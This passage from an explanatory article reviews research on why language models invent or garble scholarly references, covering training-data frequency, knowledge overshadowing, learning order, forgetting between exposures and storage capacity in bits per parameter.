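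Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Qwen3's developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so even the least-mentioned countries may have appeared often enough for the model to learn their capitals well. Alternatively, the researchers' frequency estimates may not match Qwen3's training text, because they came from a general collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia. The first explanation would apply much less to most papers, because even a small country appears in far more documents than a typical paper does.

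### Citation counts and references

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Junichiro Niimi tested the frequency explanation on references. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 to suggest five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics, without search, then looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar and recorded each paper's citation count. For 81 references to real papers, a program scored how similar GPT-4.1's version was to the true one, where 1 means that the two texts are essentially the same.

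The correlation between similarity and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 to 100 citations counts as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 reproduces references almost word for word once a paper has more than about 1,000 citations.

Many of these references were less accurate than "almost word for word" suggests. The line Niimi fitted to the results gives an average similarity of about 0.74 at 1,000 citations and 0.94 at 10,000. One reference with a similarity of 0.80 had the right title and first author but the wrong co-authors, journal or conference, volume and pages. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi's longer analysis of the same 100 references, classifies 15 as completely correct, 68 as containing errors and 17 as invented.

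Niimi also describes a paper that GPT-4.1 invented about RFM, a method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. GPT-4.1 combined RFM with customer lifetime value (CLV). The table compares the parts of the invented reference with real publications.

| Part of the invented reference | What exists |
|---|---|
| Authors: P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan, R. Sciandra and J. Sikora | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan are co-authors of a 2007 marketing paper |
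| Title: "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | A 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee, "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis" |
| Journal of Direct, Data and Digital Marketing Practice | A real journal |
| 2010, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10 | No such paper, although the journal's volume 9 dates from 2008, so volume 12 is plausible for 2010 |

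The invented title begins with the same four words as the real one, but GPT-4.1 continued with "Customer Data", a much more common phrase than the real title's "Iso-Value Curves". It also gave two surnames that belong together, but with the wrong initials for both. These errors would be expected if common combinations fill the gaps left by a weak memory of the paper.

The study covers only one model, one field and 100 references. GPT-4.1 chose the papers itself, and they were unusually famous, with a median of 818 citations. The prompt may also have caused some of the errors. It asked for recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023, and GPT-4.1 gave that year to several well-known older papers. Citation counts are only a proxy for how often a reference appears in the training text.

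Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) avoid several of these problems in *Dreaming Up Authors*. They chose 9,108 papers from eight fields, with up to 100 papers per field at each of 13 citation levels. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the title and year of each paper and asked for its authors. Because the researchers chose the papers, the models couldn't pick ones they recalled well. All the papers date from 2019 or earlier, so recent publication can't explain the failures.

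The error rate is the number of wrong and missing names divided by the number of different names in the model's list and the true list combined. If a paper has five authors and a model gives three of them plus two wrong names, four of the seven different names are errors, so the error rate is 57 percent. The rate was above 98 percent for rarely cited papers and below 37 percent for highly cited ones. The trend was the same in all three models and all eight fields.

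Zhong and colleagues also checked whether citation counts indicate how often a paper appears in training data. They searched two public collections of training text for the titles and first authors of 6,048 papers. Papers with four citations or fewer hardly ever appeared, while papers with more than 128 appeared consistently more often. The search missed some mentions because it required nearly identical spelling and capitalization, but the results support using citation counts to estimate frequency.

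Their data also show that few papers would reach Niimi's threshold. Half of the 1.9 million papers they sampled from had seven citations or fewer, and only about one in 800 had more than 1,024. That share might be somewhat higher with Google Scholar's counts, but nearly all papers would still fall below 1,000 citations.

### When a well-known fact displaces a rarer one

Even when a fact appears fairly often in the training data, a model can give the answer to a more common fact with mostly the same wording. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this knowledge overshadowing in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. In their example, a model was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered "Kim Jong Un", because "North Korea" influenced the answer more than "singer" did.

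To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained models on artificial sentences made of random tokens. Each common sentence pattern had a rarer counterpart with mostly the same tokens but a different ending. The common patterns appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the rare ones. The researchers then calculated a relative error rate:

relative error rate = (how often the model gives the common ending to the rare pattern) / (how often it gives the common ending to the common pattern)

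For example, if a model completes the common pattern correctly 90 percent of the time and wrongly gives the rare pattern the same ending 45 percent of the time, the relative error rate is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. The relative error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, so increasing the ratio from 2 to 10 had the same effect as increasing it from 20 to 100. Errors also became more common when the two patterns shared more of their tokens.

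Suppose two papers each appear 500 times in the training text. One has a distinctive title, and the other has a title much like that of a classic paper that appears 50,000 times. A model is more likely to give the wrong authors for the second paper, because the classic with the similar title is 100 times as common.

When Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", it named Kaplan, the first author of a much better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay. This is only one example, and the controlled experiments used artificial text, so it is hard to say how many reference errors arise this way.

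Models made similar errors in other studies. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 named Noam Shazeer as the first author of the Switch Transformers paper, which has more than 3,000 citations. Shazeer is its third author, but he also co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", one of the most cited papers in AI, so his name probably appears more often in training data than those of the first two authors. The error was more extreme in *Predictable Confabulations*, where Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same famous book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

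Larger models also showed more overshadowing in these experiments, even though *Predictable Confabulations* found that they recall references better. Both results could be true if larger models learn more rare facts overall but still confuse those that compete with a much more common fact. The artificial sentences may also exaggerate the effect, because real papers differ in topic, date and other details that can help a model tell them apart.

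### Why frequency favours a consensus

Thousands of documents can repeat a consensus, but most papers' details appear in only a few. In the invented field described earlier, the shared finding was 400 times as common as any one paper's reference. If accuracy rises by ten percentage points for every tenfold increase, as it did for BLOOM-176B, that difference alone would produce an accuracy gap of about 26 points. This estimate is rough because it applies an old model's results on trivia questions to a different task. It also ignores the added difficulty of getting every part of a reference exactly right.

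Some parts of a reference also appear more often than others. Papers often cite others in the text by first author and year, as in "Kandpal et al., 2023", so the first author's name appears more often than the other authors' names. Titles also appear on web pages and in discussions, where volume and page numbers are rare. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* gives this difference in frequency as the likely reason GPT-4.1 recalled titles and first authors at lower citation counts than it did journals and page numbers.

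The publication year does not fit this explanation well. It appears in nearly every citation of a paper, yet GPT-4.1 often got it wrong, even for very famous papers. One reason may be the sample year in the prompt. Another may be that every recent year appears in millions of references, so many wrong years also seem likely to the model.

Models generally recall references to famous papers well, which supports the frequency explanation. GPT-4.1 reproduced the reference for the Swin Transformer paper with all eight authors and the correct page range, and *GhostCite* found that the references models repeated most often were to well-known papers such as U-Net and NeRF. These references have the same format as others and contain just as many arbitrary names and numbers, so if format were the main obstacle, models would not recall them any better.

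The frequency explanation also predicts that models will recall general knowledge poorly when it is rare in their training data. The survey by Badhe and colleagues reports that models do well on common diseases but poorly on rare ones, and that they can pass a bar exam yet make up answers about local laws. This is some evidence for the prediction, but these tasks involve reasoning as well as recall. A better test would compare how well a model recalls a little-known consensus with how well it recalls the reference for a famous paper. If frequency is the main cause of the gap, the model should do better on the reference.

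Even for highly cited papers, the author lists in the tests by Zhong and colleagues contained many errors. The researchers attribute most failures on rarely cited papers to trouble retrieving the authors rather than missing knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* similarly found that the strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts it tested but still failed to recall many of them. Frequency may therefore affect how easily a model can retrieve a fact as well as whether it has stored it.

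## Why does training pick up general patterns before individual facts?

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. A pattern that many documents share influences nearly every step, while a detail of one paper influences only the steps in which that paper comes up. A model therefore tends to learn what references in a field look like before it learns any particular reference. If a paper is rarely mentioned, the model may never learn much about it beyond that general pattern.

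### A thousand invented references

Pretraining lowers the model's error in predicting the next token. The error is larger when the model gave the correct answer a lower probability, and one can measure it in bits:

prediction error = log₂(1 / probability of the correct answer)

If a model considers eight answers equally likely, the correct one has a probability of 1/8 and the error is 3 bits.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 references from one field, each with a journal and a page range. At first the model assigns equal probability to 1,024 journals, which gives an error of 10 bits. It also assigns equal probability to every number from 1 to 1,024 for both the first page and the last page, which adds 20 bits, for a total of 30 bits per reference.

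The model can then learn two general patterns. The field publishes in only eight journals, about equally often, so the error for the journal falls from 10 bits to 3. Papers in the field are 8 to 23 pages long, so only 16 last pages are possible for a given first page, and the error for the last page falls from 10 bits to 4. After that, only details of individual papers are left to learn.

| What the model learns | Bits saved per reference | References affected | Total bits saved |
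|---|---|---|---|
| The field uses eight journals | 7 | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Papers are 8 to 23 pages long | 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| One paper's journal | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| One paper's page range | 14 | 1 | 14 |

Learning one paper's page range reduces the model's error on that reference more than either pattern does, but learning the field's journals reduces the total error across the collection 500 times as much. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on the current text fastest. If that text includes 50 of these references, all 50 move the model towards predicting the same eight journals, but each page range requires a different adjustment.

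Knowing the journal and pages of all 1,000 papers would save another 17,000 bits, more than the 13,000 saved by the two patterns. The model learns the patterns first because training is gradual, not because the details matter less to the total error. Once it has learned the patterns but not the details, it can write a reference with a journal that the field uses and a page range of believable length. But it has only a one in eight chance of picking the right journal and a one in 16,384 chance of picking the right pages.

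### Learning about people who don't exist

Zucchet and colleagues observed this order in small models trained only on invented biographies. Their standard model had 44 million parameters and learned about 64,000 people. Each person had a unique name and a random birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city, so the model could not infer any of these facts from the others. The researchers tested each person's facts in sentence patterns that the model had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting a training sentence.

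The model very quickly learned which answers were possible. After a phrase such as "received their education in", it gave some probability to each of the 200 universities in the data. Without information about the individual, it could do no better than give the right university a probability of about 0.5 percent. Its performance stayed at this level for a while, which the researchers call a plateau. It began to connect particular people with their universities, employers and other details only after the plateau.

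The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which ranged from 4,000 to 256,000. In the standard experiment, each person appeared about 32 times over 16,000 training steps. With twice as many people, each would have appeared half as often. Zucchet and colleagues take the longer plateau as support for a statistical explanation, in which a person has to appear several times before the model can detect that certain details belong to them.

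They also found a cause in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word affects the next prediction. Early in training, the model mostly attended to words such as "received their education in", which are enough to predict that a university comes next. To predict the right university, it has to attend to the person's name, and it learned to do this during the plateau. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had finished the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Attention patterns from the first 500 to 1,000 steps of training slowed learning compared with those of an untrained model. Learning the general pattern can therefore delay learning about individuals.

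Uneven data shortened the plateau. When some people appeared much more often than others, the model learned to look up facts by name from the frequent ones, and could then do the same for everyone else. But it took longer to learn facts about the people who appeared least often. The plateau was shortest when frequencies fell off somewhat less steeply than under Zipf's law.

A model can also be at different stages for different facts. In one experiment, 8,000 of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest. By the end of training, the model gave correct answers about these "celebrities" but was right about the others only about half the time. By a rough calculation, each celebrity had appeared about 90 times by then, and each of the others about 11 times. Something similar would explain how a model can recall the full reference for a famous paper but only the usual form of a reference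 for an obscure one.

### When false answers appear

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. During the plateau, it spread its probability over the possible answers for these people, which was appropriate because it had no information about them. Shortly afterwards, as it began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it also started giving confident but wrong answers about the unknown people. Its error on them rose above that of a model that has learned only the general pattern.

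The model was still less confident about unknown people than about those it had learned about, so its probabilities contained some information about which answers to trust. The result suggests that the same training that produces correct answers can also produce false ones, even before any chatbot training. But the experiment measured probabilities in sentences the researchers supplied, and the model had no option to say "I don't know".

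### Larger models and ordinary text

Real training text is much more varied than these biographies. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area of France, but France appears about three times as often in the training text they used.

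The first models had 163 million parameters and were trained on ordinary text with some added country comparisons. They began by choosing the country they had seen more often, which is a reasonable shortcut because larger countries tend to appear more often. They then tended to choose whichever country came first, or whichever came last, in the question, and chose by actual size only later.

A model got past the shortcuts only if enough of its training text compared countries. At 0.01 percent, it never did. At 0.1 percent, it began to use the countries' actual sizes after about 2,500 steps, and at 1 percent, within the first 1,000. When the researchers made all countries about equally common, the preference for frequent countries was weaker and the model answered correctly sooner. This is evidence that uneven frequencies help cause the order of learning.

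Chan and colleagues found the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, which had trained on natural text without the added comparisons, although not every model went through every phase on every task. This makes it more likely that the biography experiments apply to full-sized models, but a preference for familiar country names is much cruder than knowledge of a field's consensus.

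Individual facts can also disappear and come back during training. *LensLapse* (2026) describes a tool for viewing a model's predictions at different points in training. In its examples, the model could complete a simple piece of code by step 1,000 and common phrases by steps 2,000 to 3,000. "Tokyo" first became its top prediction in a factual sentence at step 8,000, and "Washington" in another at step 32,000. But "Tokyo" was then not the top prediction for most of steps 12,000 to 56,000, and it ranked first in only 10 of the 38 saved versions of the model. These are a few examples from one model, so they are weak evidence for a general order.

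### One wording or several

Other things matter besides how often a fact appears. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a model can answer questions about facts it has seen in only one wording. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each. They trained a model on the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked it about the other half.

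| How each person's biography appeared in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One wording, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, with the sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, with the sentences in shuffled orders | 96.6% |

The model in the first row had memorized the biographies. When it read them, it predicted the first token of each detail correctly more than 99 percent of the time. On the questions, it did best on birth dates, which always came directly after the name, but answered 33 percent of those correctly. Training a larger model on the biographies 1,350 times did not solve the problem.

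Allen-Zhu and Li explain the failure by the cues that the model had linked to each detail. They trained a simple classifier to predict a person's details from the model's internal activity at different points in the biography. When the model was trained on one wording of each biography, the classifier could hardly predict the employer until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding text, such as the combination of birth date, home town and university. A question supplies only the person's name, so it lacks most of these cues. When the model was trained on five shuffled wordings, the classifier could predict nearly all the details as soon as it reached the person's name.

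Allen-Zhu and Li also found two ways to improve answers about people whose biographies appeared in only one wording. When they mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half. Answers also improved when other people in the training data had several varied biographies.

### What this could mean for references

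A reference keeps nearly the same words each time it appears, with its parts in one of only a few orders, whereas a consensus appears in many wordings. If the biography results carry over, a model should reproduce a paper's details in a reference list more easily than it answers a separate question about them. For instance, it might link the page numbers to the journal and volume just before them, and so fail to recall them when a question gives only the title.

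The order of authors and title could matter too. Many citation styles put the authors first, so training on reference lists teaches a model to predict the title from the authors. Zhong and colleagues tested the reverse by giving models a title and year and asking for the authors, which may have made their test harder. However, a paper's first page and most web pages about it put the title first.

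Applying this to references is an inference, and there are reasons to think the effect is smaller than in the biographies. Ordinary training text contains many questions and answers, which helped in the mixed experiment. Famous papers appear in prose as well as in reference lists, which may teach the model to look up details by title, even for less famous papers. Finally, when a user asks for a list of references, the model can give them in the form in which it learned them, so the fixed wording can't explain most errors in such lists.

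The closest test is in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026), which tracked 230 common facts, such as countries' capitals, through 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B. It tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice. If a model stores each fact in one place for all uses, then once it can give a fact in one format, it should be able to give it in any other format it has learned to handle. In 47.9 percent of the 1,031 testable cases, the fact had not appeared in the other format by the expected time. The figure was 50.3 percent for a model with 32 billion parameters.

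Elhelo and colleagues also found that facts generally carried over from formats in which the model writes the answer to other formats, but not the reverse. This is somewhat encouraging for references, since writing a reference list is also text completion. But the experiment varied how the researchers asked for a fact, not how the model had learned it. A capital city appears in many different sentences during training, so the result does not settle whether appearing in a fixed form makes references harder to recall.

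### Learning without copying

The biography experiments by Zucchet and colleagues show fairly directly that a model can learn a fact without memorizing its wording, because the model gave correct details about a person in sentences it had never seen about that person. The evidence from Kirchenbauer and colleagues is more mixed. In their experiments, documents about invented events made up 5 percent of the text in each training step.

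The models got better at answering questions about the documents well before the strongest ones could recite the documents' endings word for word. The structured lists of facts helped least with the questions, even though the model's error on the lists fell to almost zero. Memorizing text and using the facts in it therefore depend on partly different conditions.

The improved answers may not have come from learning individual facts. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 31.9 to 45.3 percent for events in its training documents. For events not in any of its training data, it rose from 30.5 to 43.4 percent. The gains differ by only about half a percentage point, so most of the improvement must have come from something the two sets of questions had in common.

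One cause was a flaw in the questions, nearly a third of which had "Western and Eastern" as an answer option. Of the model's new correct answers about events it had not read about, 30 percent were on questions where it had first chosen this phrase and later stopped. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models pick up general patterns quickly than that they learn individual facts without copying.

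Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues (2026, *FROM GIST TO VERBATIM*) found a similar pattern in an image generator. When learning to reproduce one picture, it captured the picture's meaning first and took about 21 times as many steps to make similar progress on its exact appearance.

### Forgetting between exposures

A model also loses part of what it has learned about a fact while it trains on other text. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, an early study of this, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued training partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 training steps apart. Others appeared ten times in different wordings, and a third group appeared only once.

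Each time a fact appeared, the model's probability for the correct answer rose, then fell until the fact appeared again. Identical copies produced larger gains at first than reworded ones, but the model tended to forget them faster, so both led to similar results in the end. The advantage of varied wording was small and did not appear in every test. One smaller model forgot facts from reworded passages slightly faster than facts from identical ones.

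The gain shrank roughly linearly with the logarithm of time. For identical passages in a model with 7 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in the number of steps removed about a quarter of the original gain. According to the fitted line, about 60 percent of the gain was left after 100 steps and 35 percent after 1,000, and none would be left after about 105 billion tokens of other text.

Chang and colleagues suggest that this creates a threshold for learning. Mentions of a fact must be close enough together for each one to add to what is left of the previous gains. Otherwise, the model forgets each mention before the next one comes, and longer training on the same mix of text does not help.

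This could help explain the gap in the invented field from earlier, where the shared finding appeared about 2,000 times and each reference about five times. If these mentions were spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens, the finding would come up once every 7.5 billion tokens and each reference once every 3 trillion. By the same fitted line, more than a quarter of the gain from one mention of the finding would remain at the next, while the gain from a mention of a reference would be gone before that reference came up again.

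However, the estimate of 105 billion tokens is very uncertain. Chang and colleagues followed the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the last inserted passage, and they warn that the threshold probably varies between kinds of facts. Larger models also gained more from each exposure, so their threshold may differ. The calculation illustrates how forgetting could widen the gap, but it does not predict how many mentions a reference needs.

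Models can forget much faster when the training text changes abruptly. Zucchet and colleagues took a model that had learned about 64,000 people and trained it only on new ones. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies prevented only part of the loss. More training on people the model had seen only rarely did not cause the same rapid loss, and it raised accuracy on them from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. By analogy, it may be easier to improve a model's recall of obscure papers from its original training text than to add papers published later.

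## How much can a model store, and what is left out?

Developers fix a model's number of parameters before training starts, so the model can hold only a limited amount of information about its training text. A rough estimate suggests that the references to all scholarly works would fit in a model of modest size, so this limit doesn't seem to explain why models recall references less well than general consensus. Most references seem to be missing because the training text mentions them too rarely, although larger models can learn a reference from fewer mentions.

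### Measuring storage in bits

In a later paper using their invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many facts a model of a given size can store. They counted in bits, so a detail with n equally likely values takes log₂(n) bits. The table shows the number of bits for one person.

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birthplace | 200 | 7.64 |
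| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Degree subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | Follows from the employer | 0 |
| Total | | about 47.6 |

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about between 10,000 and 10 million people, with each fact appearing 1,000 times in training. From the models' prediction errors, they calculated how many bits of these facts each model must contain, then divided that number by the model's parameter count. The result peaked at about 2 bits per parameter and never exceeded 2.3. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold about 200 million bits, or the details of roughly 4 million people.

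The figure of 2 bits per parameter hardly changed with the model's shape or design, or with the number and length of the facts. Storing the trained model's parameters as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers barely reduced capacity, but 4-bit numbers reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. That comparison depends on a guess about how much knowledge those texts contain.

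### Why another measurement gives 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so every token carried 11 bits and every sequence 704. A model that has memorized a sequence gives its tokens high probabilities, and a compression program can use those probabilities to write the sequence in fewer bits. The saving measures what the model has memorized:

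bits memorized = bits needed without the model − bits needed with the model

With larger datasets, the total saving rose and then levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter.

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits do not contradict each other, because the two experiments measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, although their models also had to learn the English sentences that contained the facts and to give each fact in many wordings. The models in the other experiment only had to learn strings of tokens in a fixed order, so 3.6 bits measures verbatim memorization. The figure of 2 bits is probably the better guide for the link between a paper's title and its authors.

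Both figures can vary with the experimental setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues but used random labels, and measured only about 0.78 bits per parameter. Estimates based on any of these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model kept less information about individual passages and became better at predicting text it had never seen. One possible reason is that a model without room to memorize passages separately has to rely on what they share. If so, a full model would lose the details of single documents and recall a consensus better than a specific reference. But the researchers had removed duplicate passages, so the experiment does not show what happens to details that several documents repeat.

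### Would every reference fit?

We can estimate how much room references need by counting bits in the same way. Suppose the model already has the title of a paper with four authors and needs to supply the rest of the reference. The numbers in this table are assumptions, chosen to be easy to follow.

| Part of the reference | Assumption | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| First author | One of about a million researchers | 20 |
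| Three co-authors | Each one of about 4,000 likely collaborators | 36 |
| Year | One of 16 plausible years | 4 |
| Journal | One of 64 plausible journals | 6 |
| Volume | Follows from the journal and year | 0 |
| Pages | As in the thousand invented references earlier | 14 |
| Total | | 80 |

Suppose also that there are 200 million scholarly works and that a model stores 2 bits per parameter. Then:

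parameters needed = 80 × 200,000,000 / 2 = 8 billion

That is the size of Llama 3.1 8B, and about 2 percent of the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If the model also had to store titles and DOIs, the bits per reference might double, which would raise the number of parameters needed to 16 billion. If it stored only 1 bit per parameter, that number would double again, to 32 billion. Many current models are much larger.

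A model can't use all its parameters to store references. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B can store about 1.5 trillion bits, or a tenth of a bit for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, so it has to leave out nearly all the exact wording of its training text. References would still need only a small share of the model's capacity.

A consensus takes far less space to store than the references behind it. In the invented field from earlier, 400 papers reported the same finding. Recording whether the effect is positive, negative, mixed or absent takes 2 bits, while the 400 references take 32,000 bits. A fuller statement of the finding might take a few hundred bits, but the model needs to store it only once.

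### Space or mentions?

Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, the maximum fell to about 1 bit. Even 1 bit per parameter would leave a large model plenty of room for references, but most papers appear far fewer than 100 times, judging by the citation counts that Zhong and colleagues collected.

A further experiment used text closer to real training data. One eighth of the text described people the model was meant to learn about, each of whom appeared 100 times. The rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. The model stored about one twentieth as much about the first group as it did when trained on them alone.

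The model had learned almost nothing about the other people, so facts about them can't have filled its storage. They must have interfered with learning in some other way, perhaps by causing the model to forget the useful facts between appearances, as in the experiments by Chang and colleagues. More appearances largely solved the problem. When the useful facts appeared 1,000 times, storage of them was only 1.3 times lower than with 100 appearances and no filler.

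Two variations support this reading. Filler text that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm. When the researchers put a special marker in front of every useful biography, storage fell by a factor of only 2 instead of 20. The marker apparently helped the model identify which text was worth learning, without adding any capacity. A website's name might do the same for real text. More speculatively, a heading such as "References" might have the opposite effect if most of the entries below it appear only once.

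A recent challenge to the figure of 2 bits also suggests that lack of space is not the main obstacle. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on up to about 50,000 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the smallest model that learned every fact. Its width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each doubling of the facts required about the same extra width. They argue that earlier researchers trained too briefly to see this.

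The result is less dramatic than it sounds because Basareh and colleagues count the parameters that represent the names in the facts separately, and in their experiments this part of the model grows with the number of facts. Their training schedule is also very different from the exposure an obscure reference gets. The work may raise the upper limit on what a model could store, but it is little evidence of what a model retains about a paper that the training text mentions ten times.

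They also found that models needed less room for facts with a logical structure. For example, if a relation always holds in both directions, a model can learn that rule and store half as many facts. A field's consensus probably offers many such shortcuts because its claims support one another, whereas page numbers offer almost none.

The number of mentions therefore looks like a tighter limit than model size for most papers, but the two interact. A model can learn all of a set of facts that each appear only 100 times if it has enough parameters for the number of facts. A larger model can thus partly make up for sparse training text, even if the smaller one had spare capacity.

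### A formula for size and frequency

*Predictable Confabulations*, which tested 38 models on 24 topics, combines both influences in one formula. The topics were in six groups of four, each ordered from broad to narrow. The health group, for example, contained health, infectious disease, malaria prevention, and insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria. The researchers asked the models for 9,120 references and received 8,913.

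A program called SourceVerify looked up each reference in OpenAlex, Google Scholar and other databases. It compared up to five fields: the title and identifier (25 percent of the score each), the authors (20 percent), and the year and venue (15 percent each). Matching fields earned full marks, unconfirmed fields earned none, and fields that contradicted the real record lost marks. Another language model then judged whether each paper was relevant to the topic. The final quality score, from 0 to 1, is the product of the two judgements.

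Four people checked 288 of the references. SourceVerify's results matched 94 percent of their ratings. All 17 mismatches were real papers that the program had failed to confirm, and each of those references contained at least one error. The program passed no invented references, so the scores are more likely to be slightly too low than too high. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, but the published agreement figures exclude that person's ratings.

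*Predictable Confabulations* explains the results with an idea called superposition. A model represents each fact as a direction in a space with many dimensions. There are more facts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and retrieving one fact also brings up faint traces of others.

The model then recalls a fact if the fact's signal is stronger than the noise. The signal is stronger for facts that appeared more often in training. The noise comes from the overlaps between directions and is lower in larger models. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. This would explain how a larger model can recall more from the same number of mentions.

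The researchers fitted a formula of this general form to 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works in OpenAlex that mention the topic in their title or abstract. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a 405-billion-parameter model and the topic of climate change, which about 1.2 million works mention, the sum in brackets is 3.86 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 1.47, and σ(1.47) is about 0.81. The table compares this with a smaller model and a much narrower topic.

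| Parameters | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

According to the formula, a model needs about twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works. The researchers estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, while the rounded numbers above give about 33 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, has 1.6 trillion.

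The formula accounts for 60 percent of the variation in scores. Model size alone accounts for 42 percent, and the number of works adds another 18 points. Much of the rest must come from differences in training, because models of the same size can perform very differently. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 across all topics, while Qwen3 8B averaged 0.05 with thinking turned off.

### From templates to obscure papers

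The kinds of error also change with model size. SourceVerify fully confirmed 30 percent of the references from Llama 3.1 8B, 63 percent of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 72 percent of those from Llama 3.1 405B. The share it could not match to any real paper fell from 42 to 18 to 13 percent. The remaining references were to real papers but had some fields wrong.

The smallest models often filled in a template. Llama 3.2 1B, which kept repeating Dahl's *Polyarchy*, gave 215 references, of which only 22 were verifiable. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. These models had learned what a reference looks like and which names are common, much like the model in the biography experiments before it could connect details to individual people.

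Larger models recalled more papers, including less famous ones. The difference in median citations between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B was part of a wider trend across ten models, in which each tenfold increase in size cut the median citation count of recalled papers by more than half. The threshold of about 1,000 citations that Niimi found for GPT-4.1 is therefore probably specific to that model.

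*Predictable Confabulations* is a correlational study, and larger models may also have had better training data. The number of works on a topic is only a proxy for how often its papers appear in the training text, and it also affects how many papers a model can choose from. A model asked for ten papers on climate change can name the ten best known out of more than a million, while rural school dropout may not have ten well-known papers. The formula may therefore reflect the number of famous papers on a topic as much as the number of mentions per paper.

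The signal-to-noise account is also less certain than the formula. The researchers use it to motivate the curve's shape, but other mechanisms could produce the same shape. For example, a larger model might learn more from each mention, as Chang and colleagues found.

### Do newer models store more?

Models of a given size have become much better at reasoning in recent years. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests whether they have also become better at recalling rare facts. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Many ask for the year an institution was founded, or for a computer scientist's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or co-author. Li sorted the questions by testing six models of increasing ability. Each question's tier depended on the weakest model that answered it correctly, and the last tier was for questions that none of them answered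 correctly.

The questions concern facts that a model can't work out. If an institution could have been founded in any of about 500 years, storing the right year takes about 9 bits, and better reasoning does little to reduce that. The same is true of page numbers and co-authors.

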